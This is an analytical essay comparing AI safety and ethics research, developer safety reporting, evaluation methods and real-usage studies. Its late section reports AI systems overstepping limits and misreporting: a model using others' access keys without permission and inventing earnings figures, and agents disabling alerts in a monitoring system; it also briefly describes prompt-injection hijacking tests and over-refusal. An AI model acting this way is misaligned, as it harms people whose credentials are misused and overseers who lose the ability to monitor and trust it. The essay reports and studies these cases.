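Two people have a link if they have written a paper together. Roytburg and Miller's percentages for each field work out to about 47 of every 100 links joining two safety authors, 36 joining two ethics authors and 17 joining one of each. If people chose co-authors without regard to field, only about half of the links would join authors in the same field, rather than about 83%. These figures cover only authors with at least two papers in the sample, who are 22% of all authors in it.

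The method exaggerates the separation, because co-authors share papers and each author's score comes from those papers. For example, two people who have published only with each other must have the same score, so their link counts as evidence of separation whatever they wrote about. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks in which they shuffled the authors' labels at random. But shuffling also removes the built-in similarity between co-authors, so the comparison can't show how much of the 83.1% is due to that similarity.

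Roytburg and Miller also don't explain how their calculation assigned people with mixed records to one field or the other. These people make up 51% of the people in the network, and every link between the fields must involve at least one of them, because someone who has written only pure safety papers cannot have a joint paper with someone who has written only pure ethics papers.

Another of their measures shows a milder division. They checked how often two authors were connected by a chain of at most five co-author links. This was true of 23.6% of pairs of safety authors, 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors and 16.9% of mixed pairs. An ethics researcher was thus slightly more likely to be connected in this way to a safety researcher than to another ethics researcher.

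Roytburg and Miller didn't record authors' employers or whether a paper studied a released system, so their results are only indirect evidence about the criticism of companies. The most relevant result is that the conferences as a whole had nearly equal numbers of safety papers and ethics papers, which cover bias, privacy and accountability.

### The evidence behind safety papers

Silva and Oduro looked at what kinds of evidence researchers use, which is much closer to the question of systems in use. Their sample contains the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, seven on machine learning and language technology and three on ethics and society. They mainly argue that AI safety ignores anti-Black racism, but many of their results concern safety research in general.

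Language models sorted the papers. A paper counted as safety if it aimed to understand, align or secure highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Research on harm to people and groups, such as discrimination or loss of privacy, counted as ethics. Work on the reliability of narrower systems went into a third class. This left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

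The table shows the share of papers that used each method or type of evidence. A paper can appear in several rows.

| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Analysis of a model's internals | 37.6% | 2.2% |
| Attacks on a model | 21.4% | 3.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Data from participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
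| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Over six years, about 17 safety papers used evidence from deployed systems. About 200 ethics papers did, but that is only one in twenty of the ethics papers. Even researchers who study harm to people mostly measure models with automated tests.

These percentages are somewhat uncertain. Silva and Oduro had a second language model repeat much of the sorting, and one researcher reviewed the cases where the two models disagreed, but the published checks don't cover the labels for types of evidence. The models also read only titles and abstracts, so they could have missed usage data that a study mentioned only in its main text.

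Silva and Oduro also counted how many abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, even in a single sentence. Of the 2,182 safety abstracts, 246 (11.3%) did, compared with 3,286 of the 4,226 ethics abstracts (77.8%). The second language model assigned the same label to 85% of papers.

The difference comes largely from the definitions. Silva and Oduro define ethics as research on harm to people and groups, so most of that research could hardly have appeared under safety. They also didn't count general references to "harmful content" or catastrophic risk as harm to people. A paper on stopping a chatbot from explaining how to make a bomb might therefore fall among the 89%, even though its purpose is to keep people from being hurt. Across the two classes combined, 55% of the papers mention harm to people.

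The share also varies within safety research. It was 2% for interpretability, 17% for alignment training and 22% for red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses. An interpretability paper may be about how a small experimental model works, which would explain why its abstract doesn't mention anyone who might be harmed.

The results on race are harder to attribute to the definitions. Only eight safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that the sorting rules class most research on bias as ethics, so they also examined all 254 papers with a focus on race, whichever class they were in. Only three described racial harm in the language of safety. The others included studies showing that toxicity filters and alignment training, which are meant to make systems safer, can harm speakers of African American English. The researchers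 still presented this harm as a matter of ethics.

Catastrophic risk received hardly more attention. Silva and Oduro found only 28 papers (1.3% of safety research) on biological risk, dangerous capabilities, deceptive models and the control of models that may resist their developers. Most safety papers (72%) were about the model itself, covering interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training. There was too little work on catastrophe at these conferences for it to have crowded out work on everyday harm.

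### A growing number and a falling share

Safety research grew from 34 papers in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of all the papers in Silva and Oduro's sample. Ethics research grew from 318 to 1,213 papers, only slightly faster than the total number of papers at the conferences. In 2025 safety overtook ethics for the first time.

The share of safety research abstracts that mention harm to people barely changed, from 10.6% in 2020–2022 to 11.3% in 2023–2025. The number of such papers rose from about 17 to about 229 because the field grew.

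The result is different when safety and ethics papers are counted together. About 71% of them mentioned harm to people in 2020 and about 44% did in 2025, assuming the percentage for ethics papers stayed constant, since Silva and Oduro give only one figure for the whole period. The number of safety and ethics papers rose from roughly 250 to 1,090 over the same years, and their share of all conference papers rose from 3.6% to 5.4%. Research that mentions harm to people has therefore grown, but it has become a smaller part of research on AI's risks.

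None of this shows a trend in deployment-stage research, since an abstract can mention harm to people even if the paper didn't study a released system. Silva and Oduro don't give yearly figures for evidence from deployed systems, and 17 papers would be too few to show a trend.

### One hiring study under five definitions

If researchers at Google found that a hiring tool prefers applicants with White-sounding names, researchers who count safety papers would disagree about whether to include the study. Chalkidis and Søgaard would count it as safety, under discrimination, and Strauss and colleagues probably would too, under ethics and bias. Silva and Oduro would call it ethics, as would Roytburg and Miller, who gave their language model a study of gender bias in hiring as an example of an ethics paper. Delaney and colleagues would leave it out because it doesn't concern a large-scale risk.

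This explains how two seemingly contradictory findings could both be true of largely the same papers. Chalkidis and Søgaard found that discrimination and hate speech were among the most popular safety topics at conferences, whereas Silva and Oduro found almost nothing about race in safety research.

The definition of safety research also changes how large the field appears. For 2025, Chalkidis and Søgaard classed about 12% of conference papers as safety research, while Silva and Oduro classed 6.4%. Adding ethics papers roughly doubles Silva and Oduro's figure, to 12.4%. The match may be partly a coincidence, because the two samples include different conferences and Chalkidis and Søgaard classified papers using only keywords.

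Silva and Oduro made a more direct comparison using 4,317 of Roytburg and Miller's papers that were also in the new sample. The two studies largely agreed about ethics, with Silva and Oduro's first round of sorting classing 81% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics papers as ethics. However, Silva and Oduro classed only 27% of Roytburg and Miller's 1,882 safety papers as safety, 31% as reliability, 32% as general machine learning and 10% as ethics. Roytburg and Miller had counted work on making any system robust, such as an image classifier that still works in poor light, while Silva and Oduro were interested mainly in the most capable models.

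The choice of conferences also affects the counts. The three ethics conferences supplied only 2.5% of Silva and Oduro's papers but 55% of those with a focus on race. None of the four teams included CHI, which publishes research on how people use technology, so all the conference counts probably understate research with users.

### Companies and the rest of the field

Of these counts, only Delaney and colleagues' covers company papers. Silva and Oduro also defined safety narrowly, so companies and conferences can be roughly compared. The conference column combines some of Silva and Oduro's categories to match the company ones.

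| Topic | Three companies, 2022 to July 2024 (80 papers) | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 (2,182 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback, alignment training and oversight | 39% | 23% |
| Interpretability | 24% | 35% |
| Robustness and attacks | 13% | 25% |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 11% | 0.5% |

The categories don't match perfectly. In the last row, only the company figure includes tests of whether a model is inclined to cause harm. Some papers may appear in both columns because company researchers publish at these conferences.

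Still, most of the work in both columns is about models rather than their users. The clearest difference is in testing for dangerous capabilities, on which the companies published nine papers in two and a half years and the conferences published eleven in six years. This fits the criticism that companies concentrate on catastrophic risk, but it doesn't show that academics make up for it by studying systems in use, and their conferences contain very few such studies.

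Strauss and colleagues' rough estimate also suggests that companies and universities devoted similar shares of their testing papers to issues after release. Their figure of 15–35% is far higher than Silva and Oduro's 0.8% for safety papers, partly because it covers only testing papers and includes user studies, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

Chalkidis and Søgaard suspect that academics follow the industry's lead. If so, companies might be part of the reason why universities show the same imbalance. Companies may also do more research on systems in use than they present at conferences, because they can publish it in reports on their own websites, which Silva and Oduro excluded, or keep it private.

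Silva and Oduro plan to release the label for every paper. Anyone could then make a better comparison fairly easily by adding the authors' employers from OpenAlex. The 17 or so safety papers with evidence from deployed systems would be too few to divide between companies and universities, but the 200 ethics papers might be enough.

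## What companies test and report when they release a model

Companies also write about safety in system cards and similar release reports, which Strauss and colleagues left out of their count. These reports do not appear to make up for the shortage of papers on harms to users. A review of 186 of them found little about bias, privacy and other everyday harms, even though developers can test for many of these before release.

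### Scoring 186 reports

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, collected the technical reports, system cards, blog posts and press releases that developers published with 186 models between 2018 and September 2025. They looked in each for seven kinds of social impact:

- bias and stereotypes
- sensitive content, such as toxic language
- performance disparity, where a model works worse for some groups than for others
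- privacy
- environmental cost
- financial cost
- the labour of the people who label data and moderate content

Reuel and colleagues scored each report from 0 to 3 on each of the seven topics. On bias, for example, a report with no evaluation scored 0, one that only stated "we check for bias" scored 1, and one that gave just a benchmark result scored 2. To score 3, a report had to explain the test well enough for readers to understand what the result meant. For environmental and financial cost, they also accepted figures on hardware and resource use.

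Developers' reports averaged 0.72, and evaluations by outsiders averaged 2.62. Scores were whole numbers, so more than a quarter of the developers' scores must have been zero.

Three of the seven dimensions (environmental cost, financial cost and labour) concern how a company builds a model more than what the model does to its users. The last column of this table excludes them.

| | Average of all seven | Bias, sensitive content, disparity and privacy |
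|---|---|---|
| Google | 1.17 | 1.48 |
| Meta | 1.18 | 1.13 |
| OpenAI | 0.74 | 1.10 |
| Anthropic | 0.51 | 0.83 |

The change raises every company's average except Meta's, because Meta reports its environmental impact in unusual detail. But even Google's average stays below 2, the score for reporting only a benchmark result.

Tests for dangerous capabilities don't count towards any of the seven dimensions, so a system card with a hundred pages on biological weapons would add nothing to a company's score. This may explain part of Anthropic's low average. The scores also measure the detail of the reporting rather than the quality of the tests, so a developer that carefully described a poor test of bias would still receive a 3.

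Universities that release models score slightly higher overall than industry, with an average of 0.77 compared with 0.55, but lower on bias, with 0.38 compared with 0.74. The university averages could come from as few as eight models, so neither difference means much.

Reuel and colleagues deliberately excluded effects on people and society, such as loss of trust or growing inequality, because these depend on how people use a model. In the hiring example, swapping the names on job applications would count, but finding out whether recruiters then turned away more Black applicants would not. A developer could therefore score 3 on everything without studying any users. The low scores suggest a different problem from the one critics usually describe, which is that companies say little about everyday harms even at the pre-deployment stage, where they supposedly focus most of their attention.

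### Less on bias and the environment, until late 2025

Reuel and colleagues found that reporting on bias and environmental impact had declined. Some of the developers they interviewed attributed this to changed priorities. The table below combines the study's quarterly averages into longer periods, weighted by the number of models.

| | 2018–2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | January–September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
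| Models | 10 | 17 | 38 | 74 | 47 |
| Bias | 1.20 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Environmental cost | 1.20 | 1.59 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| Sensitive content | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Privacy | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| All seven | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.42 |

Bias scores fell by a third between 2023 and 2024. Environmental scores fell steeply in 2023 and again in 2025, while scores for sensitive content barely changed before 2025. The table's overall average is about 0.55. The headline figure of 0.72 is probably higher because it also includes reports that developers published after release.

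An average like this can fall even if no developer's reporting gets worse, because developers that report little may release more models. Reuel and colleagues therefore also compared successive models from the same company. Google's reports averaged 2.4 across the seven dimensions for PaLM 2 in May 2023 and 0.1 for Gemini 2.0 in December 2024. Meta scored 3 on bias for three consecutive models, ending with Llama 2, and no more than 1 for any of the next four.

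The decline was uneven. Meta still scored 3 on environmental cost for Llama 4 in 2025. Google's main Gemini models scored 0 from the start, although its Gemma models, which anyone can download, initially scored higher.

In the third quarter of 2025 the overall average rose from 0.28 to 0.66, its highest since early 2024. The average for bias rose from 0.32 to 1.09, for sensitive content from 0.55 to 1.36, and for privacy from zero to 0.64. The average for environmental cost fell further, to 0.18, and that for labour stayed at zero.

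The quarter includes only 11 models, so one detailed report can raise the average for a dimension by 0.27 (3 ÷ 11). Gemini 2.5 scored 3 on privacy, which accounts for over 40% of that quarter's privacy average. It would take several more quarters to tell whether the decline had ended. The 2026 conference version of *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* still describes reporting on bias and environmental impact as declining, but it covers the same number of developers' reports, so it probably adds no newer models.

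### Why outside evaluations score so much higher

Much of the gap between 0.72 and 2.62 may come from the way Reuel and colleagues found their sources, which would make it weaker evidence than it appears that outsiders examine models more thoroughly than developers do.

Reuel and colleagues included developers' reports regardless of content. To find outside evaluations, they searched for phrases such as "evaluating foundation models on" followed by a keyword for one of the seven dimensions. (A foundation model is a general-purpose model that other products can build on.) They kept peer-reviewed papers from 2024 onwards and added papers that team members knew of and online leaderboards found with similar searches. A search for bias evaluations returns papers that evaluate bias, so the outside sources could hardly score 0.

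Suppose ten developers each release a model. Three publish a detailed bias test and score 3, and seven publish nothing and score 0, so the average is 0.9. A researcher who searched only for bias tests would find just the three detailed reports and calculate an average of 3, with the difference due entirely to how the reports were selected.

Peer review widens the gap further, since reviewers expect authors to explain their methods and nobody expects this of a press release.

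Reuel and colleagues also ran a regression that accounted for factors such as the year and the type of organisation. For bias, it gave a log-odds ratio of −3.71, which means that the odds of a higher score were about 41 times lower for a developer's own report. But a regression cannot correct for the missing zeros. A fairer comparison would give each model a zero wherever no outsider had tested it. That would probably lower the outsiders' average considerably, because they concentrate on well-known models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. Reuel and colleagues have released their scores, so someone could do this calculation.

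The preprint draws on 183 post-release sources. Of these, 152 came entirely from outsiders, 13 from developers testing only their own models, and 18 from developers testing both their own and other companies' models. The conference version has 248 third-party sources. A larger sample makes the outsiders' average more precise but doesn't remove the selection effect if the additional sources came from the same kind of search.

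Developers' reports are thin by any comparison. Outsiders can partly make up for that on bias and harmful content, because anyone with access to a model can test it. But they cannot find out who labelled the training data or how much electricity the training used unless the developer tells them. About 12% of developers' reports mentioned labour.

### Beyond the single prompt

Longer reports would not help much if the tests missed the harms in question. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 200 safety evaluations and described three gaps. Too few tests covered anything other than text, such as images (the modality gap). Several ethical and social risks had no test at all (the risk coverage gap). Most tests examined a model on its own and ignored the setting in which people would use it (the context gap).

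All 16 authors worked at Google DeepMind, so researchers at a leading company had published much of the criticism about six months before Strauss and colleagues did.

The context gap is the most relevant of these to the debate about systems in use, and it has narrowed somewhat since 2024. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* set out how developers should design, run and report safety tests. Anthropic uses its own results to decide whether a model is ready for release, which safeguards it needs and what to research next, so a poor test can distort all three decisions.

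One of Anthropic's concerns is the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that a model turns down. A model could get a perfect score by refusing every question about suicide, but it would then be useless to a person in crisis. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that Anthropic considers that kind of refusal a failure in itself and recommends also measuring how often a model rejects harmless requests. A few weeks later, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis took a similar approach in *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduced an index that combines five evaluations to measure how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones.

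Anthropic also objects to single-prompt tests, because people often get harmful information out of a model gradually. The newspaper Business Standard describes one of Anthropic's examples, in which a user plans a romance scam but claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question seems innocent on its own, so the scam can be recognised only from the whole conversation.

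A longer conversation gives a model more chances to make a mistake, even if nobody is trying to manipulate it. If a model answered safely 98% of the time and its errors were independent, it would give 20 safe answers in a row only about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). In practice errors are unlikely to be independent, since a user who gets one bad answer may press for more. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) found in a small experiment that models with safe first answers often became unsafe as a hostile conversation went on.

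Anthropic recommends testing models in simulated conversations. One AI model plays the user and responds to whatever the tested model says, so the conversation can go differently each time. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point.

Other researchers have built such tests around a particular use. *CompanionSafe* (2026) covers AI companions, which are chatbots that play a friend or partner. The simulated user has a personality, a situation and instructions to press the companion on a particular safety issue. The companion model receives only its own character, the conversation so far and a cue to reply, so it has no information about what the test is for. The researchers generated 1,300 conversations at each of four lengths (one, three, five and seven turns), and another model judged whether each was unsafe. They could then compare the failure rate at each length:

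failure rate = unsafe conversations ÷ all conversations of that length

AI judges make this affordable, but they introduce errors. Anthropic says a judge may score longer answers higher, or pass a harmful answer because it includes a warning. It recommends checking the judges against human experts.

Simulated users improve on single prompts, but whoever designs the simulation decides what the users do, so the results don't show how often real customers behave that way or whether any of them came to harm. Anthropic's definition, which sums up a safety evaluation as the question "Given a specific input, did the model do the right thing?", has a related limit. If someone gradually withdraws from their friends over six months of talking to an AI companion, the model may not have given a wrong answer to any single input. A developer would have to follow users over time to notice the change.

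Realistic tests also carry risks. A model with internet access during a test is closer to the product people will use, but it can do damage outside the test. After incidents of its own, Anthropic temporarily stopped many of the tests that gave models internet access.

### Who runs the tests in system cards

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) traces every evaluation cited in 75 system cards to the organisation that ran it and that organisation's funders. Companies ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves, and outsiders ran the other 166 or so, roughly two per system card.

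The same outside evaluators appear in several developers' system cards, and some receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate. Their funding comes mainly from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and is more concentrated than chance would explain. If these funders care most about certain risks, outside testing may concentrate on those risks too. Checking this would require sorting the 519 evaluations by subject as well as by funder.

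A high internal share is not necessarily a fault, since the developer controls access to the model before release and can be expected to do most of the testing. The count also gives a benchmark that takes an afternoon the same weight as an expert study that takes a month, so a few substantial outside studies could matter more than dozens of internal benchmarks.

These outside evaluators are also in a different position from most of those in Reuel and colleagues' sample, who published independently after release. A developer chooses what to cite in its system card and may be reluctant to cite an evaluator whose earlier work embarrassed it. The 32% is therefore best read as the share of outside work that developers include in their own documents, not as a measure of all the independent testing a model receives.

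### A risk that OpenAI dropped and restored

Before it tests anything, a company has to decide which risks to look for. Several companies publish safety frameworks that list the dangers they will track. In *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (2026), a preprint that also appeared on the site Future of Being Human, Maynard compares safety and compliance documents from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. (Maynard worked on an earlier version with Fable 5, an Anthropic model, and then rewrote it alone.)

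Maynard found that severe, easily quantified risks appear in every kind of document. Companies write fluently about harmful manipulation, such as election interference, where the law requires them to, but most of their voluntary frameworks leave it out.

OpenAI is the clearest case. Its first framework, in December 2023, covered four risks, each on a scale from low to critical: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; models acting autonomously; and persuasion. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion because it had limited the framework to severe harms, meaning those that kill or seriously injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. In May 2026 it published a new framework in response to laws in California and the European Union. The new framework included harmful manipulation, though OpenAI described its approach to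 that risk as exploratory.

Maynard sees little sign that manipulation became more dangerous in the intervening year, and attributes its return to the new rules. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but the change was to a list of risks, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI's research changed.

When OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025, it said it would address the risk through its usage policies and by investigating misuse, which apply mainly to systems in use. The removal therefore may not show a loss of interest in how products affect people. If OpenAI did as it said, it moved the problem from before release to after release, the opposite of what critics accuse companies of. Outsiders had no good way to check, because the policies and investigations came with no commitments comparable to the framework's public thresholds and dated versions.

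Maynard also proposes four filters that determine which risks remain in voluntary frameworks: whether a company can measure the risk, how severe it is, whether anyone can audit the company's handling of it, and how much managing it would put the company at a competitive disadvantage. The severity filter has good support in OpenAI's case, because OpenAI gave severity as its reason. The competitive filter is harder to confirm from public documents, since a company is unlikely to admit that it dropped a risk to keep up with rivals.

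### Tests that the public never sees

All of these reviews depend on what companies choose to publish. *Selon un rapport, les développeurs chinois d'IA ne publient les résultats*, a Reuters story by Baptista from October 2026, describes an attempt to count how often Chinese developers publish safety results. SemiAnalysis, a research firm in California, examined 857 models that nine large Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek, had released since 2021. It found safety results for 31 models (3.6%), but only nine (1.1% of the total) had results available by launch day. It found no safety disclosure for 813.

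SemiAnalysis counted only specific findings about a named model, for example on harmful output, privacy or dangerous capabilities. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, SemiAnalysis did not count general claims that a company had evaluated a model or trained it to be safe. Reuel and colleagues would have scored such claims 1.

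The percentage also depends heavily on what counts as a release. Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains that SemiAnalysis did not count a main model's results for its other sizes and versions. A company that publishes thorough tests of its best model, but no tests of the nine smaller versions released alongside it, therefore has a rate of 10%. SemiAnalysis warned against ranking by percentage because companies name and divide their models differently.

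Chinese companies' reporting looks much better in Reuel and colleagues' scores than in SemiAnalysis's study. DeepSeek averages 0.77 across the seven dimensions, slightly above OpenAI and well above Anthropic, partly because it reports its financial costs. On sensitive content alone, Z.ai scores 1.43, OpenAI 1.29 and DeepSeek 1.20. Both studies could be accurate, since SemiAnalysis used a stricter standard and counted many more versions of each model.

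SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for US companies. US companies publish system cards for many of their major models but also release smaller versions, so nobody can tell how unusual 3.6% is until someone applies the same rules to them. No major Chinese developer had published tests of a leading text model covering cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control together. This result is more telling because the number of smaller versions doesn't affect it.

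China's binding rules mainly govern applications and their effects on users, and do not require developers to assess or publish the risks of a model's capabilities. One would therefore expect companies under these rules to publish few model tests, and the small number is weak evidence of how well they protect their users.

Some tests do not appear in a model's release documents. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that a state-affiliated Chinese institute evaluated 15 models from three companies in 2025. The institute has found serious risks in Chinese models but has published most of its results without naming the model. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* adds that many Chinese developers withhold details of their internal safety tests.

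Outsiders can sometimes test for risks that a company's published results leave out. Z.ai published no results on how well its GLM-5.2 model resists hijacking, in which hidden instructions make an AI agent work for an attacker. CAISI, a US government body that tests AI models, then ran its own tests, hiding attacks in emails, calendar events and documents.

If a release report gives no results for a harm such as bias, the developer may not have tested for it, or may have tested for it and not published the results. Counts of papers have the same weakness because they also miss unpublished tests. A law requiring publication could reveal existing results, but if nobody has tested for a harm, someone must first do the research.

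## Studies of systems in use, and who has the data

Companies have published large studies of how people use their products. Anthropic has searched 1.5 million conversations for signs that its chatbot, Claude, was distorting users' beliefs or decisions, and OpenAI has searched more than three million for signs of emotional involvement with ChatGPT. No university could have done either study alone. They are the best evidence against the charge that companies ignore what happens after release, though each counts no more than a small benchmark in a tally of papers. However, the companies chose the questions, studied consumers rather than business customers, and did not release the conversations.

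### How Clio summarises a million conversations

Chatbot conversations can contain sensitive information, such as details of users' illnesses, their marriages or their employers' plans, and there are too many for people to read. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes the tool Anthropic built to study them. AI models read the conversations, and Anthropic's analysts see only summaries of large groups of them.

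Suppose a woman tells Claude that her manager at a shoe shop in Leeds has cut her shifts since she announced her pregnancy, and asks what she can do. Clio would process the conversation in five steps:

1. A model notes some basic features, such as the language and the topic. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details, so the topic might become "advice on a workplace dispute about pregnancy".
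2. Clio turns each topic description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar descriptions have similar numbers. A standard statistical method, k-means clustering, then sorts the conversations into groups.
3. A model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and summary, again without private details. The woman's conversation might end up under "advice on discrimination at work".
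4. Clio arranges thousands of these groups under a few dozen broader headings.
5. Analysts explore the groups on a map or as a tree. They can colour the map by, for example, how often Claude refused to help.

Clio also discards any group with too few conversations or separate accounts. Another model removes summaries that still contain private information, including anything that could identify a small organisation such as the shoe shop. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the final summaries.

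Anthropic's researchers tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they already knew. Clio matched 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real conversations are messier, but the result suggests that Clio can sort them by topic fairly well. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so computing costs are unlikely to explain why companies publish so little of this research.

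Tamkin and colleagues then analysed a million conversations from Claude's free and Pro accounts. Building web and mobile apps was the most common task, at over 10%. That reveals little about harm, but Clio also uncovered a network of automated accounts that were using Claude to write spam for search engines, and Anthropic banned them. Nobody could have recognised the network from a single conversation or a test before release, because the problem was what a group of customers was doing.

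### Signs of harm in 1.5 million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Clio's methods to look for a specific harm. The researchers, from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group, call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they have false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. In the paper's example, someone is deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI model could convince this person that the forest is only scrubland, pressure them into putting economic growth first, or write a public comment for them that misstates their views.

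The sample was 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. A small model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model rated the potential for each kind of disempowerment in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The ratings measure only the potential for harm because a transcript rarely shows someone's true values. Where the potential was moderate or severe, the model also checked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user expressing regret or acting on a false belief.

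| Finding | Share of conversations | About one in |
|---|---|---|
| User in a severely vulnerable state | 0.3% | 300 |
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% | 1,300 |
| Signs that beliefs were distorted | 0.048% | 2,100 |
| Signs that actions were distorted | 0.018% | 5,600 |

Some users came to believe in elaborate conspiracies against them, with Claude's encouragement, and ended relationships or moved home as a result. Others immediately regretted sending a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted.

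Rates vary widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Software conversations make up roughly 40% of Claude's use, so a chatbot that people use mainly for personal advice could have a much higher overall rate. Sharma and colleagues estimate that 100 million conversations a day would include about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs, but this assumes that Claude's rate applies elsewhere.

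They think their figures for actual harm are probably a lower bound, because most people who regret following a chatbot's advice don't go back and tell it. But classification errors could also inflate the figures. If the model wrongly flagged harm in one of every 2,000 harmless conversations, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05%.

The published checks don't rule this out. Over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale a random guess would be that close between half and three-quarters of the time. Measuring such rare events well would require people to read many of the flagged conversations, which Clio's privacy rules are meant to avoid.

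### When users like what harms them

Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations that users sent to Anthropic as feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than average. These conversations became more common over the year, especially after May 2025. The researchers don't know why, and the increase may simply reflect a change in who sent feedback.

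The approval ratings matter because companies use people's preferences to train models. OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it released a GPT-4o update that flattered users and withdrew it within days. OpenAI later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believed had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The usual pre-release tests and a trial with a small number of users had looked good, although some expert testers felt that something was off.

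OpenAI therefore had data from real use and relied on it, but the data measured whether people liked the model. A test for flattery before release might have prevented the mistake, while more research on systems in use would not have if it had measured the same thing. Sharma and colleagues found a similar weakness in an experiment with artificial prompts, where a model that Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes preferred the more disempowering answer.

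### ChatGPT's heaviest users

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies that OpenAI conducted with the MIT Media Lab. The first used 25 automatic classifiers to search ChatGPT conversations for emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot calling someone "honey". The researchers focused on a voice feature and compared a random sample of its users with "power users", who had been among its 1,000 most active users on at least one day. They also collected 4,076 survey responses.

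Even most power users rarely or never triggered the classifiers. But in the top tenth, emotional cues were common, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations. People who considered ChatGPT a friend also triggered the classifiers more often, which suggests the classifiers were detecting something real.

Such data cannot show whether ChatGPT makes people lonely or lonely people talk to it more. The second study was therefore a randomised trial. The researchers recruited 2,539 people and paid $100 to those who finished. OpenAI did not run the trial on ordinary customers, partly because the researchers believed that people should give their consent before being included in experiments on their emotional well-being.

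The 981 people who finished the trial used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each of them one of three versions (an engaging voice, a neutral voice or text only) and one of three tasks (personal conversations, practical ones or no set topic). Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. The trial is the most direct of these studies because it measured how people were doing rather than what they typed.

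On average, participants ended the month less lonely but also socialising less. All nine groups used ChatGPT, so it is unclear whether either change would have happened without it. Participants who used it most were lonelier, socialised less and showed more signs of dependence. But they chose how much to use it beyond the minimum, so it is again unclear whether ChatGPT caused these differences.

The comparison between versions is stronger evidence because the study assigned participants to them at random. For a given amount of use, people with either voice reported less loneliness and less dependence than people with text. But if an engaging voice harms people by keeping them talking longer, comparing people who talked for the same amount of time would miss that harm. The engaging voice with no set topic was the most common combination among the tenth of participants with the most use.

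### Misuse and misbehaving models

Companies also publish accounts of misuse. Strauss and colleagues cite one from Anthropic in spring 2025, which described people using Claude for recruitment fraud, malware and political influence campaigns run through fake social media accounts. This is evidence from real use, but it covers only cases that the company caught and chose to describe, so it can't show how common misuse is. Strauss and colleagues also object that such reports cover only people who intend harm. They would not include a shop that turns away good applicants because its hiring tool is badly built.

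In September 2026 OpenAI promised to report more regularly on misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with reports on six cases. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, OpenAI admitted that its earlier disclosures had been ad hoc and that it had often waited to report several cases together. In one case, a model that couldn't find some earnings figures searched for other people's access keys and used them without permission. When that failed too, it made up the figures and attributed them to the source it had been asked to use.

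Any employee can now flag a case, and The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* explains that senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether to investigate it further. OpenAI warned that the six reports don't indicate how often models misbehave. In October, OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had interfered with an internal monitoring system, as Ghaffary (2026) reported in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*.

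These reports are weak evidence against the criticism that companies neglect harm to users. At least four of the six cases involved models that were still in training or that OpenAI had not released. The framework also covers only unintended behaviour, so it would exclude a companion app that keeps a lonely teenager talking until three in the morning if its developer designed it to prolong conversations.

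### Business customers, and what outsiders can check

| Research | What it measures | Customers using the API | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
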